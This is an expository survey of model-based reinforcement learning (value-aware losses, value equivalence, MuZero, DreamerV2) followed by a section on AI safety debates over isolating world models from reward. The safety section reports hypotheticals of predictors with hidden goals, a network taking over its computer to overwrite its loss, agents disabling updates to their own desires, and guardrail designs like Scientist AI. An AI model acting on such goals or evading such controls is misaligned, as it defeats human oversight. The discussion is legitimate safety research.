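The proof depends on the model using one parameter for two different rates. With a separate parameter for the progress bits, maximum likelihood would recover both rates exactly and the problem would disappear. The result therefore identifies a risk for models that are too small or badly structured for their data. It doesn't show how often large networks fit that description, though a real execution log does resemble the example, with a few tokens for the score and many more for progress.

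### Choosing a program without predicting its run

Lee and colleagues also argue that predicting a run cannot add information. The agent computes the predicted log from the task and the code, which it already has, so no decision based on the prediction can beat the best decision based on the task and the code. Their theorem compares ideal decision rules, so a real network of limited size might still decide better after working through what a program will do. They acknowledge that experiments are needed to determine which method works better in practice.

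ForeCritic is a language model with nine billion parameters that reads two machine-learning programs and gives the probability that each would score higher. It was trained on 5,000 pairs of programs, labelled by which one had scored higher when executed. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the same network before this training. When neither program had appeared in the training data, it was right 71.5% of the time. General-purpose language models, including some that reasoned about each run before answering, scored between 53% and 62%.

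ForeCritic's probabilities were also reliable enough to act on. In 38% of pairs, it gave one program at least a 90% chance of being the better one, and it was right in 95.2% of those cases. Lee and colleagues then installed it in three agents that search for good machine-learning programs. The mean time per task fell by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5. Two agents kept almost the same scores, and the third improved from 0.527 to 0.607. A similar selector that was right on only 56% of pairs lowered the scores of all three.

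These experiments show that a direct selector can work well, but they don't isolate the effect of what it was trained to predict. ForeCritic had learned from thousands of executed programs, unlike the language models it beat. A fairer comparison would use the same runs to train one network to predict the logs and another to pick the winners. Two of the three agents also had no world model to replace, so they saved time by skipping real executions. The agents' scores come from one run on each of ten tasks.

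### Weighing errors by their effect on value

ForeCritic doesn't model the run. An agent that has to plan many steps ahead can't easily do without a model, so it needs one that predicts what follows each action but is judged by the values it leads to. In *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017) proposed a loss that judges a model this way. They called it "an overkill" to estimate a full generative model when the agent will only use it to make decisions.

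Let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, let $\hat P$ be the model's estimate, and let $V$ be a value function. The error that matters for planning is the difference between the expected value of the next state under the two distributions:

$$\left|\sum_{s'}\left[P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\right]V(s')\right|$$

The designer doesn't know the right $V$ while the model is still learning. Farahmand and colleagues therefore choose a set $\mathcal F$ of value functions that the planner might use and train against the worst of them. The full loss is the average over states and actions of

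$$\sup_{V\in\mathcal F}\left|\sum_{s'}\left[P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\right]V(s')\right|^2.$$

In the extreme case where every state has the same value, this loss is zero for any model, however badly it predicts. A model trained with a likelihood loss would still need data to learn distinctions that make no difference. The value error is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ times the largest value in the set, so sufficiently accurate prediction guarantees a low value-aware loss but is not required for one.

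How much less the model has to capture depends on $\mathcal F$, the set of value functions the designer allows for. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that if $\mathcal F$ contains every function whose value changes no faster than a fixed rate from one state to another, the worst-case error equals the Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the model's next-state distribution into the true one. It does not depend on reward, so a designer who allows for too many value functions is back to training a predictive model, though with a different measure of error.

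The search for the worst value function is also hard to carry out. Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, avoids it by using the value functions that the planner actually produces. Many planners start with a rough estimate, $V_0$, and improve it in stages. To calculate the next estimate from $V_k$, the planner needs only the expected value of $V_k$ in the next state, so the model has to be right about that one quantity. Training minimises the average of

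$$\left|V_k(s')-\sum_{x}\hat P(x\mid s,a)\,V_k(x)\right|^2$$

over recorded transitions, where $s'$ is the state that the agent really reached and $x$ runs over the states it might have reached. The planner then updates its estimate and the model is fitted again.

The resulting gradient trains the model for reward accuracy, with the value of an observed state as the target. But $V_k$ only estimates this value, so early in training the model may learn to be accurate about the wrong quantity.

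Farahmand proves that for a fixed value function, the fitted model's value error is at most the smallest that any model in the chosen class could have, plus a term that shrinks with more data. So a simple class can do well even if none of its models resembles the environment.

Despite the theory behind them, value-aware losses had brought little improvement in experiments, and *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based* (2022) investigates why. It proposes returning to the ordinary squared prediction error but scaling it by the gradient of the current value function, so that errors count for more in directions where the value changes steeply.

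### Value equivalence, worked through

Grimm and colleagues turned the same idea into the definition of value equivalence. The sum of reward and discounted future value on which such models agree is the output of the Bellman operator, which a planner applies repeatedly to evaluate a policy $\pi$:

$$\mathcal T_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb E\left[r(s,A)+\gamma v(S')\right]$$

Here $A$ is the action that the policy picks, and $S'$ is the state that follows. Let $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ be the same operation carried out with the model in place of the environment. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

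$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v \quad\text{for every } \pi\in\Pi \text{ and every } v\in\mathcal V.$$

A model can be value equivalent to the true environment even if what it predicts never happens. Suppose an action leads to state A, which has a value of 10, with probability 0.3, and otherwise to state B, which has a value of 0. Ignoring discounting and immediate rewards, the true expected value is 0.3 × 10 = 3. A model that predicts the action always leads to C, a state with a value of 3 that the action never actually reaches, gives the same expected value. It is therefore value equivalent to the environment for this value function.

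Suppose we add a second value function, under which A is worth 0, B is worth 10 and C is still worth 3. The true expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the model's is 3, so the model fails. Every model that passes the first test gives C some probability $c$ and divides the rest between A and B in the ratio 3 to 7. Its expected value under the second function is $7-4c$, which equals 7 only if $c$ is zero, so only the true distribution passes both tests.

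In general, each additional policy or function adds a condition the model must satisfy, so it can remove models from the set but never add any. Policies matter because a model is tested only on the actions they take. If $\Pi$ contained only the policy of taking the ring road, the delivery robot's model could predict anything about the bridge. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the sets of policies and functions include every possible one, the only model left is the true one, or none if the designer's class of models doesn't contain it.

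A model has to meet only a few conditions to be correct for every function and every policy. Expected values are linear, so a model that gives the correct expected values of two functions also gives the correct expected value of any weighted sum of them. Only functions that are not such sums add new conditions. With a finite number of states, as many linearly independent functions as there are states are enough to cover all functions, and one policy for each available action is enough to cover all policies.

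Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. In the three-state example, suppose the model must give one state a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. The likelihood is highest when the model favours B, the most common result, but the predicted value is then 0.13. Favouring C, which is impossible, gives a predicted value of 3.04, very close to the true 3. If a different action were worth exactly 2, an agent using the more likely model would take it and get 1 less on average than it could have, while an agent using the model that favours C would choose correctly.

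### What proper value equivalence changes

The definition leaves designers with an awkward choice. With too few functions, the model may mislead the planner, and with too many, it has to be right about everything. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, reduce this difficulty by comparing the results of applying the Bellman operator many times. As the number of applications grows, the result approaches the policy's own value function, whatever function the planner started from. In the limit, the condition becomes

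$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi$$

where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the policy's value function in the model and $v_\pi$ is its value function in the environment. The designer no longer has to choose any functions, because the policies determine them.

This allows models that the earlier definition ruled out. In the example, the function that gives B a value of 10 was arbitrary. If no policy has those values, proper value equivalence excludes that function, and the model that always predicts C is acceptable again. That model would fail if the agent could choose a reward of either 10 or 4 at A. Under the policy of taking 4, the true expected value would be 1.2, but the model would still give 3.

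Unlike the earlier definition, proper value equivalence can leave many models in the set even when it covers every policy. Grimm and colleagues prove that planning with any of those models gives a policy that is optimal in the real environment. Covering only the deterministic policies, which never choose actions at random, is enough. But leaving out even one of these can break the guarantee, because it might be the only optimal policy. The model may be completely wrong about how parts of the state behave if they never affect value, such as the background of an image. No agent could check every policy in a large environment, so in practice the theorem describes an ideal.

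The condition also depends on the reward, as it did for the model that confused barges with repair crews. If the reward came from arriving at B instead of A, the second value function would be the real one, and the model that always predicts C would underestimate the action's value by 4.

The ideal way to train such a model is to penalise the difference between $v_\pi$ and the result of applying the model's Bellman operator to $v_\pi$. This requires the true value functions, which are hard to compute, but Grimm and colleagues show that the agent's estimates during learning can replace them as long as those estimates are approaching the true functions. They also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on this penalty, so reducing the loss also limits the penalty.

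### How MuZero plans and learns

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three functions, which are all neural networks:

$$
\begin{aligned}
s^0 &= h(o_1,\dots,o_t) &&\text{(representation)}\\
r^k,\,s^k &= g(s^{k-1},a^k) &&\text{(dynamics)}\\
p^k,\,v^k &= f(s^k) &&\text{(prediction)}
\end{aligned}
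$$

The representation function turns the observations so far, such as the recent positions on a Go board, into a latent state. The dynamics function takes a latent state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function estimates the value of a latent state and gives a probability for each action the agent might take there.

MuZero chooses moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores some sequences of actions much more deeply than others. Each simulation starts at the current latent state and follows actions that have high estimated value, that the prediction function assigns high probability, or that earlier simulations have rarely tried. When it reaches an unexplored point, the dynamics function produces a new latent state and the prediction function estimates its value. The search then uses that value to update its estimates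 for all the actions that led there. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. It then picks an action at random, with probability proportional to how often the search tried it.

Training uses recorded games. The representation function encodes the observations up to some step $t$, and the dynamics function then runs forward for five steps, using the actions that the agent really took. At every step, the loss compares three predictions with three targets:

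$$\ell_t=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r_t^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v_t^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p_t^k)\right]+c\|\theta\|^2$$

The reward target, $u$, is the reward that the agent observed. The policy target, $\pi$, is the set of action probabilities that the search produced at that step. In board games, the value target, $z$, is the final result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In Atari games, it combines the next $n$ rewards with the search's own estimate of the value after that, $\nu$:

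$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n}+\gamma^n\nu_{t+n}$$

The last term of the loss keeps the parameters $\theta$ small. Training adjusts all three functions together, with gradients that pass back through the five steps to the encoder.

MuZero's loss has no term for later observations, whereas Dreamer's decoder has to reconstruct each image and a JEPA has to predict the encoding of the next one. MuZero's latent state after three steps therefore need not resemble the board after three moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that the agent can learn internal rules that differ from the game's, provided that they help it to plan accurately.

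The dynamics function is also deterministic, so it can't represent an action that sometimes leads to A and sometimes to B. A squared-error loss is lowest when the function predicts a single latent state whose value is the average of A's and B's, so it would learn something like the model that always predicts C.

Reward therefore affects every part of MuZero's model, mostly through gradients that make its reward predictions more accurate. The policy term works slightly differently. It trains the latent state to predict which actions the search will favour, and the search favours actions with high predicted returns. But its gradient comes from the mismatch between the predicted action probabilities and those produced by the search, and does not push the predicted return upward. The value targets are less reliable in Atari games than in board games because they include one of MuZero's own value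 estimates. An error in that estimate can pass into the model and remain until observed rewards correct it.

MuZero matched its predecessor, AlphaZero, at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, although AlphaZero had been given the rules. Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which used no model. MuZero also beat SimPLe, the best earlier model-based agent, in every game. SimPLe predicts the screen, but it differs from MuZero in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that predicting the screen held it back. The Atari scores are also weak evidence about MuZero's model, because by the end of training MuZero played well with a single simulation per move, relying on its policy network alone. Other researchers have since tested directly what the model learns.

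*λ-models* (2023) compares MuZero's loss with Farahmand's iterative loss. Both penalise differences in value, but MuZero's trains both the model and the value function, while Farahmand's trains only the model. Losses of this family can also be miscalibrated, meaning that minimising them doesn't always recover the right model and value function. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) tries to correct this.

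Value-equivalent models can also be unstable, especially when states and actions vary continuously, as in robotics. According to *λ-models*, performance improves greatly with an added stabilising loss, typically one that trains the model to predict its own next latent state. This is close to the objective of a JEPA. Many systems descended from MuZero therefore restore some of the prediction that MuZero left out.

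## The safety case for walling off beliefs, and the case against

AI safety researchers care about the choice of world model for a reason other than agent performance. If an agent's predictions can shift because different ones would bring more reward, the agent is hard to trust and supervise. Some researchers therefore want to train the world model on prediction error alone and leave the pursuit of reward to a separate part of the agent. Others doubt that a training rule can keep goals out of a capable predictor.

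### Why learning to act needs a predictor

In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that agents need a protected predictor just to learn how to act. Credit assignment is the problem of turning feedback into improvements to a strategy. An agent might take the critical action at step 12 and receive the reward at step 32, with no indication of which action led to it.

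Demski claims that prediction gets its gradients "for free". If the delivery robot gives a 0.6 chance that the bridge is down and then finds it up, the observation shows which prediction was wrong and which way to correct it. The robot can also calculate how any other prediction would have scored. But if it takes the ring road and earns its usual 10, the reward doesn't show what the bridge would have earned. The robot has to estimate that, and the estimate is itself a prediction. So learning to act has two stages. The agent first learns to predict expected value, and perhaps other things, and then uses those predictions to calculate gradients for its policy.

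Demski points out that many model-free methods, which look like counterexamples, also contain a predictor. An actor-critic agent trains its critic to predict value. In their simplest form, policy-gradient methods such as Reinforce have no critic. They credit every action that came before a reward and rely on the mistakes to cancel out over many repetitions. This makes the gradients noisy and requires the agent to return to similar situations many times, which Demski doubts real life allows. Evolution is a clearer exception, since reproductive success scores each genome directly, but an animal can't use that signal to learn within its own lifetime. A predictor is therefore not strictly necessary for learning to act, and Demski calls this part of his essay intuitive and conjectural. The weaker claim that learning without a predictor is slow and noisy is enough for the rest of the argument.

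The predictor needs protection because the policy's gradients depend on it. Demski takes his warning from classifier systems, which John Holland began developing in the 1970s. In these collections of small rules, a rule that produced a good output received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. Other rules, which Demski calls parasites, accumulated money by activating useful rules without contributing anything. An agent could fail in a similar way if a prediction could gain influence by forecasting reward, as the robot's estimate for the bridge would under the return gradient. Demski concludes that we seem stuck with an "incorruptible" epistemic system, aimed only at truth, which then trains the part that acts.

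Demski counts estimating value as prediction, so his argument keeps gradients that increase return out of the protected layer but allows gradients that make reward predictions more accurate. On this reading, even MuZero's model is protected, although it learns nearly everything from reward.

### Demski's complaints about the division

Demski finds this arrangement dissatisfying and impractical, partly because practical concerns ought to influence what an agent models. The agent should predict important things and control how much computing power it uses on them, but a strict wall would keep these concerns out of the predictor along with the corrupting ones. Value equivalence partly addresses this complaint, since it uses reward, but not the return gradient, to determine what the model covers. But it doesn't determine how much computation the agent should use for each prediction.

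He also worries that a two-part agent might drop the protected layer if it could redesign itself or build a successor. One part maximizes reward and the other maximizes accuracy, so they look like two agents with different aims. In Demski's terms, the design might not "tile", meaning that the agent would not choose to reproduce it. But removing the layer would also remove what had allowed the agent to learn to act.

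How serious this is depends on the agent's goal. A robot whose goal is to deliver parcels has good reason to keep its estimate of the bridge accurate, because a false one sends it to a raised drawbridge, but a robot whose goal is a high predicted return has no such reason. Demski concedes that the division may be perfectly natural for agents that pursue their goals through only some of the available means.

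### Fitting the map to the territory

Demski develops that idea in *Partial Agency* (2019). People are supposed to change their beliefs to match reality. But a loss function measures only the mismatch, which would also shrink if reality changed to match the beliefs. The delivery robot could make its predictions about the bridge more accurate by jamming the bridge open. Why doesn't training on prediction error teach it to do that?

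Suppose that a network's answer to one question can affect the next question, $x_2$. Let $\theta$ be the network's parameters and $\ell_2$ its loss on the second question. The full effect of the parameters on that loss is

$$\frac{d\ell_2}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial \ell_2}{\partial \theta}+\frac{\partial \ell_2}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{dx_2}{d\theta}.$$

The first term measures the quality of the answer, and the second measures the benefit of making the question easier. Ordinary supervised training computes only the first because it treats the data as given, which has the same effect as putting a stop-gradient around $x_2$.

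Suppose a manipulative first answer raises the loss on the first question by 0.1 but makes the second question easier, lowering its loss by 1. Training still discourages the manipulation, even though the total loss falls by 0.9. The gradient from the first question pushes against it, while the gradient from the second strengthens whatever parts of the network answered that question well, whether or not they helped make it easy. Manipulation could survive if the same parts happened to do both, but Demski expects that to be fragile. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because it is designed to credit earlier actions with later rewards.

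So the training process itself produces the one-way fit, without any extra rule against manipulation. Demski warns that this is not a direct argument against inner optimizers (also called mesa-optimizers), which are processes inside a trained network that search for ways to achieve goals of their own. An inner optimizer could answer every training question accurately, without manipulating any data, while having a goal that the training never specified.

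In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai describes how this might go wrong. A network could come to want a low number in the memory location that stores its loss. Accurate answers would serve that goal until the network became capable of taking over the computer and overwriting the number. Another commenter replies that learned goals are usually simple and easy to state in terms of the network's inputs, whereas this one requires a detailed model of the computer. A third suggests that a network that starts out wanting accurate answers could later learn that a certain memory location always contains them, and may then begin to want the contents of that memory instead.

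### A safe part in a dangerous agent

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, makes a limited case for separation in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021). He imagines an advanced agent whose world model learns only from prediction error, while a planner and a value function pursue reward. He is fairly optimistic that the world model can be safe, but he expects the whole agent to be "dangerously misaligned by default" and says that proving the world model safe would be an infinitesimal step toward fixing that.

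His reason concerns the value function, which, as he discusses in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, determines what the agent wants in terms of the concepts its world model has learned. If the agent expects 10 points from some outcome and gets −5, a simple learning rule lowers the value of the concepts that were active at the time. The rule has no access to their meaning, so it may lower the value of the wrong ones. Over time the agent acquires a complicated set of desires that need not match the reward function, let alone the designers' intentions.

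A capable agent might also discover the rule and try to disable it so that the rule can't change what the agent wants. Byrnes compares this to how people feel about changes in their own preferences. He wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. The agent doesn't need a false belief to resist in this way, and an accurate world model would make it better at protecting the wrong desires.

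Byrnes recommends two main safeguards for the world model itself. One is to train it only on guesses about things that have already happened, which he calls postdictive learning. A language model guesses the next word of a text that someone may have written years earlier. The robot's model guesses what the camera will show at the bridge, and training compares the guess with the image after the light has reached the camera. Since the answer is fixed before the model guesses, training can't reward it for influencing the answer. Byrnes expects such a model to become good at real forecasts too, because surprises become rarer and come further in advance.

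This safeguard suits predictive models better than value-equivalent ones. Byrnes notes that temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train value functions, corrects an estimate after the agent has acted on it. MuZero trains on recorded games, but it chose the moves in those games partly by using its own value estimates.

The other safeguard is to compute gradients by backpropagation, which applies the rules of calculus to each operation in the program. Suppose the model accidentally triggers Rowhammer, a hardware flaw that lets a program alter one part of memory by rapidly accessing a neighbouring part, and overwrites the correct answer with its own guess. Trial and error would keep and improve that trick because it lowered the loss. So would numerical differentiation, which changes each parameter slightly and reruns the program to measure the effect on the loss. Backpropagation follows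 only the operations that the designers intended, which don't include the memory fault, so the model is as likely to lose the trick as to keep it. Byrnes grants that the fault could also corrupt the gradient calculation, so he calls this an improvement and not a complete solution.

He also advises people not to act on the model's internal predictions without telling it, since that can train it to make self-fulfilling ones.

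These measures remove some incentives to manipulate the world, but they don't guarantee that the model won't try. Byrnes distinguishes steps that a program takes only for their effects within the computation from steps it takes because of their effects outside. The first kind would happen for the same reasons on an encrypted computer in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. He expects good predictors to contain harmless inner optimizers of the first kind, which search for better ways to process data. If such a search uses a poor criterion, the model makes a bad prediction, which further training can correct.

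One remaining problem is that a program that has only ever worked within the computation might start to aim outside it. Byrnes's example is people who believe they live in a simulation and try to influence whoever is running it. The other is that a model might simulate a hostile agent in such detail that the simulated agent finds a way to take over the computer. He thinks the rest of a well-designed agent could learn to avoid such simulations. He is also more hopeful about models built from explicit variables linked by probabilities than about deep neural networks, where unintended calculations are harder to spot.

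### Can a predictor acquire goals of its own?

Byrnes's main argument is that training a model to predict fixed data should not teach it to try to influence the outside world. Training strengthens a behaviour when a little of it lowers the loss a little and more of it lowers the loss further, and trying to influence the world does not make those predictions more accurate.

A commenter on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* replies that a network could acquire dangerous goals without any such incentive. Training tends to find simple solutions, and a network that pursues its own goal and predicts well as a means to it might be simpler than one that only predicts. Byrnes finds this plausible for a robot trained by reinforcement learning, which has to plan in the real world anyway. A predictor doesn't need such planning, so he expects the simplest good predictor to lack it. The commenter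 objects that planning may add no complexity, because a good predictor already has to build models and search over strategies. Byrnes thinks he would disagree, but he isn't very certain.

Byrnes and Demski returned to the question in November 2024. Demski had said that there was no good notion of a "purely epistemic" system, and Byrnes proposed defining it as a system whose updates come from things being true or false, as opposed to good or bad. This definition fits a world model that the return gradient cannot change. It would also allow gradients from the accuracy of reward predictions, since a prediction of reward can be true or false.

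Demski answered that this describes the feedback, which can't determine what the system learns. A rich enough set of hypotheses will include some that predict accurately and also pursue goals. Correcting false predictions removes the inaccurate hypotheses but leaves these in place. He suggested a stricter definition, under which all optimisation in the system, whether by the training process or by something that arises within the trained network, is for accuracy alone. Accuracy here means fitting the system's model to the world, never changing the world to fit the model.

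But Demski didn't recommend building such a system. Predictions affect the world when people act on them, so he regards them as partly decisions. A system that ignored its own influence could produce harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. It would also be easy to misuse, because a user could ask it to predict what they would do now if they were soon to own a superweapon. Demski would rather have the system take some responsibility for the effects of its predictions, disclose when several different predictions would each come true if it made them, and leave important decisions to people.

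Byrnes set aside the problem of hidden goals for a different reason. An agent's agency comes from the whole system, so its world model need not be able to run arbitrary computations. Designers could choose the model from a limited class, such as Bayes nets, which consist of variables and the probabilistic links between them. If that class contained no hypotheses that plan and deceive, none could arise.

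That would answer Demski if a limited class could represent enough of the world for a very capable agent, but nobody in the exchange showed that it could. It also offers little reassurance about the models in Dreamer and MuZero, which are large neural networks. Both this idea and value equivalence would restrict the model, but they restrict different things. A value-equivalent model may leave out the colour of the boats and still have room for an inner optimizer.

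Byrnes also warned designers about interfering with a model's beliefs, even for good reasons. If they gave a model false beliefs about bioweapons to prevent misuse, for example, its training would keep pushing it to correct them. He would let the model learn accurate information and have the rest of the agent refuse to share it.

The same disagreement came up when safety researchers discussed LeCun's design for an autonomous agent, which has separate modules for modelling the world, choosing actions and measuring costs. Some saw an advantage in being able to examine each module in light of how it was trained. An overseer could also explain an action by pointing to the low-cost outcome the agent had predicted. Byrnes was moderately optimistic that the world model would remain just a world model. Another participant asked why training would produce a second optimizer in a system that already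 had one, and someone replied that every module has to optimise something to do its job. One participant thought the design easier to interpret than model-free reinforcement learning, but only if the model and the actor stay distinct throughout training, which LeCun assumes but doesn't defend. Several participants thought the complete agent would be dangerous by default, and Byrnes thinks the same of his own design.

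### Scientist AI

The most ambitious proposal to build on this separation is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the predicted risk of harm is too high.

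Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system that only answers questions can still influence the world, and they propose several measures to stop it from becoming an agent. The system learns from a fixed dataset, gets no feedback from what its answers cause, and keeps no memory between questions. Each question has a single correct probability, so the system has no freedom to choose a convenient one. The training also favours short theories. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so a hidden agenda that took ten bits to describe would make that probability 1,024 times lower. Any computing power spent on the agenda would also make the predictions worse.

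This is the reverse of the commenter's argument against Byrnes, in which simplicity favoured the network with a hidden goal. The ten-bit calculation assumes that the agenda is added to a theory that would work without it. If the ability to predict already brings with it the ability to plan, there is less to add. The calculation also applies to theories in an ideal Bayesian system, and the neural network that approximates the system may have a different bias toward simplicity. Bengio and colleagues say that this threat needs more research.

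The latest version, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), uses a single Predictor to answer the questions. Its training data separates facts from claims, so a flat-earth website counts as evidence that someone made a claim about the Earth, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. This is meant to prevent it from imitating people's goals along with their words. The central requirement is that training never favours a Predictor because of what would happen if people used its answers, though the Predictor can still learn to forecast those consequences. This requirement allows accuracy gradients but rules out the return gradient.

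Bengio and colleagues suggest a training objective that uses a stop-gradient for this purpose:

$$J(Q)=J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}};D)+J_{\text{future}}(Q_{\text{future}};\mathrm{sg}(Q_{\text{past}}))$$

Here $Q_{\text{past}}$ stands for the Predictor's explanations of the fixed dataset $D$, and $Q_{\text{future}}$ for its forecasts, including forecasts of what its own answers would cause. The forecasts use the explanations, but the stop-gradient prevents errors in the forecasts from changing the explanations. The robot's theory of why the bridge rises would depend only on past records. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether this objective meets their formal version of the requirement. They also forbid developers from choosing between saved copies of the Predictor based on how well things turned out when each was used. Such a choice would let consequences shape the Predictor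 without any gradient, so a stop-gradient could not prevent it.

Their reply to the worry about inner optimizers is a bound on how often training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group when untrained Predictors are grouped by their loss. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If at most one in a million Predictors in each group were dangerous and training made them at most 100 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most 1 in 10,000.

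The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. An inner optimizer is worrying because a single goal could produce all of its errors, so they would not be independent. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues argue that the required pattern is rare whatever causes it. But they can't calculate either number in practice, so the bound shows what has to be true for the Predictor to be safe, not that it is safe. They also concede that the network might hold beliefs it cannot express in language, so no one could check them.

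The Predictor is only part of a working system. According to *AI Safety* (2026), an external program called a scaffold receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the scaffold also has to choose among predictions when several would each come true if released. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio agreed that the design is more compatible with agency than his earlier talks had suggested.

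Critics doubt that moving agency elsewhere removes the danger. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that a question-answering system in a lasting relationship with the world is already an agent whose actions are pieces of text. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts the same kinds of alignment failure as in ordinary agents. The 2025 proposal itself accepts that asking for plans could bring back the risks of goal-seeking. Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to follow explicit rules that people can audit, which is an advantage over the learned desires in Byrnes's agent. But their safety theorem doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor.

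### What would count as a refutation

A predictor trained by backpropagation on fixed data would count against Byrnes's argument if it acted on the outside world more often than chance would explain. A single accidental memory fault wouldn't be enough, but a model that kept causing the fault and got better at it would be. Evidence that planning emerges in predictors without requiring extra resources would also undermine his argument, even if no model had yet done any harm. His further claim, that a program is safe if it never acts in order to affect the outside world, is nearly true by definition, so experiments could hardly refute it.

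Demski's argument for a protected layer would fail if someone found an algorithm that learned to act as well as the best model-based agents without predicting anything, even value. He says he would still like to know whether one exists. His objection to Byrnes is harder to test. Finding many well-behaved predictors would not refute it, because a predictor with a hidden goal could behave just as well during training. Answering it would require showing that a certain kind of feedback excludes goal-directed hypotheses, or that a capable agent can rely on a class of models too limited to contain them.

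Bengio and colleagues describe a test of their proposal. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, then search for dangerous ones among those with nearly the same loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it, because the search might have missed them.

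## Which training signal makes the better agent

Keeping reward out of the world model can hurt the agent's performance, and several experiments measure this loss directly. They use a stop-gradient to block one training signal, leave the rest of the agent unchanged and compare scores. Other experiments compare agents whose models learn from different mixtures of signals. Prediction usually matters more than reward, except when the observations are full of irrelevant detail. However, most of the evidence comes from agents trained on one task at a time.

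### Blocking one gradient at a time

In the most direct test, Hafner and colleagues compared the normal DreamerV2 agent with two altered versions on 55 Atari games, training each version separately on each game for 200 million frames. In the first altered version, a stop-gradient kept the reward head's gradient out of the latent state. DreamerV2 already keeps the actor's and critic's gradients out of the model, so no reward gradient shaped this version's latent state. In the second, the stop-gradient blocked the image decoder's gradient instead.

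| Average over 55 games | Normal agent | No reward gradient | No image gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped record mean | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Record mean | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Gamer median | 1.64 | 1.68 | 0.04 |
| Gamer mean | 11.33 | 6.18 | 0.31 |

The record measures scale scores so that random play is 0 and the human world record is 1. The clipped version counts any score above the record as 1. The gamer measures use a professional games tester's score instead of the record.

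Without image gradients, the agent barely learned to play. It did worse on 51 games, better on three and about the same on one. Without reward gradients, it did worse on 22 games, better on 15 and about the same (within 5%) on 18. If blocking the reward gradient made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 15 would arise by chance about a third of the time.

The gamer mean fell by almost half without the reward gradient, which seems to contradict this, but that average is dominated by a few games that the tester played badly, including Video Pinball. In the reference scores that Hafner and colleagues list for DreamerV3, the tester beat random play at Video Pinball by only 1,411 points, while the world record is over 89 million. An extra 100,000 points there would add about 1.3 to the gamer mean over 55 games and almost nothing to the record mean. Changes unrelated to reward can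 also lower the gamer mean. When Hafner and colleagues removed layer normalisation, a technique for stabilising training, it fell to 5.95, while the clipped record mean didn't change. They recommend the clipped record mean because a few games can't dominate it.

They also suggest that the agent may have improved on some games because a latent state that isn't tuned to past rewards generalises better to new situations. That is possible, but with this split the 15 improvements could easily be noise.

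DreamerV2's collapse without image reconstruction is weaker evidence against value equivalence than it seems, because the only reward signal that shapes its latent state is the prediction of immediate reward, which in many games is usually zero. MuZero also trains its model on values and on the results of its search, and it plays Atari very well without reconstructing images. But Hafner and colleagues put its main Atari result at 20 billion frames and 80 days of accelerator time, compared with 200 million frames and 10 days for DreamerV2. So immediate reward alone is too little to train a Dreamer-style model on DreamerV2's budget, but a richer reward-based signal might be enough.

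One weakness of reconstruction is that it may miss small details that matter to the task. Video Pinball was the one game on which DreamerV2 clearly fell behind agents that use no model. Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because the ball occupies a single pixel, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction loss.

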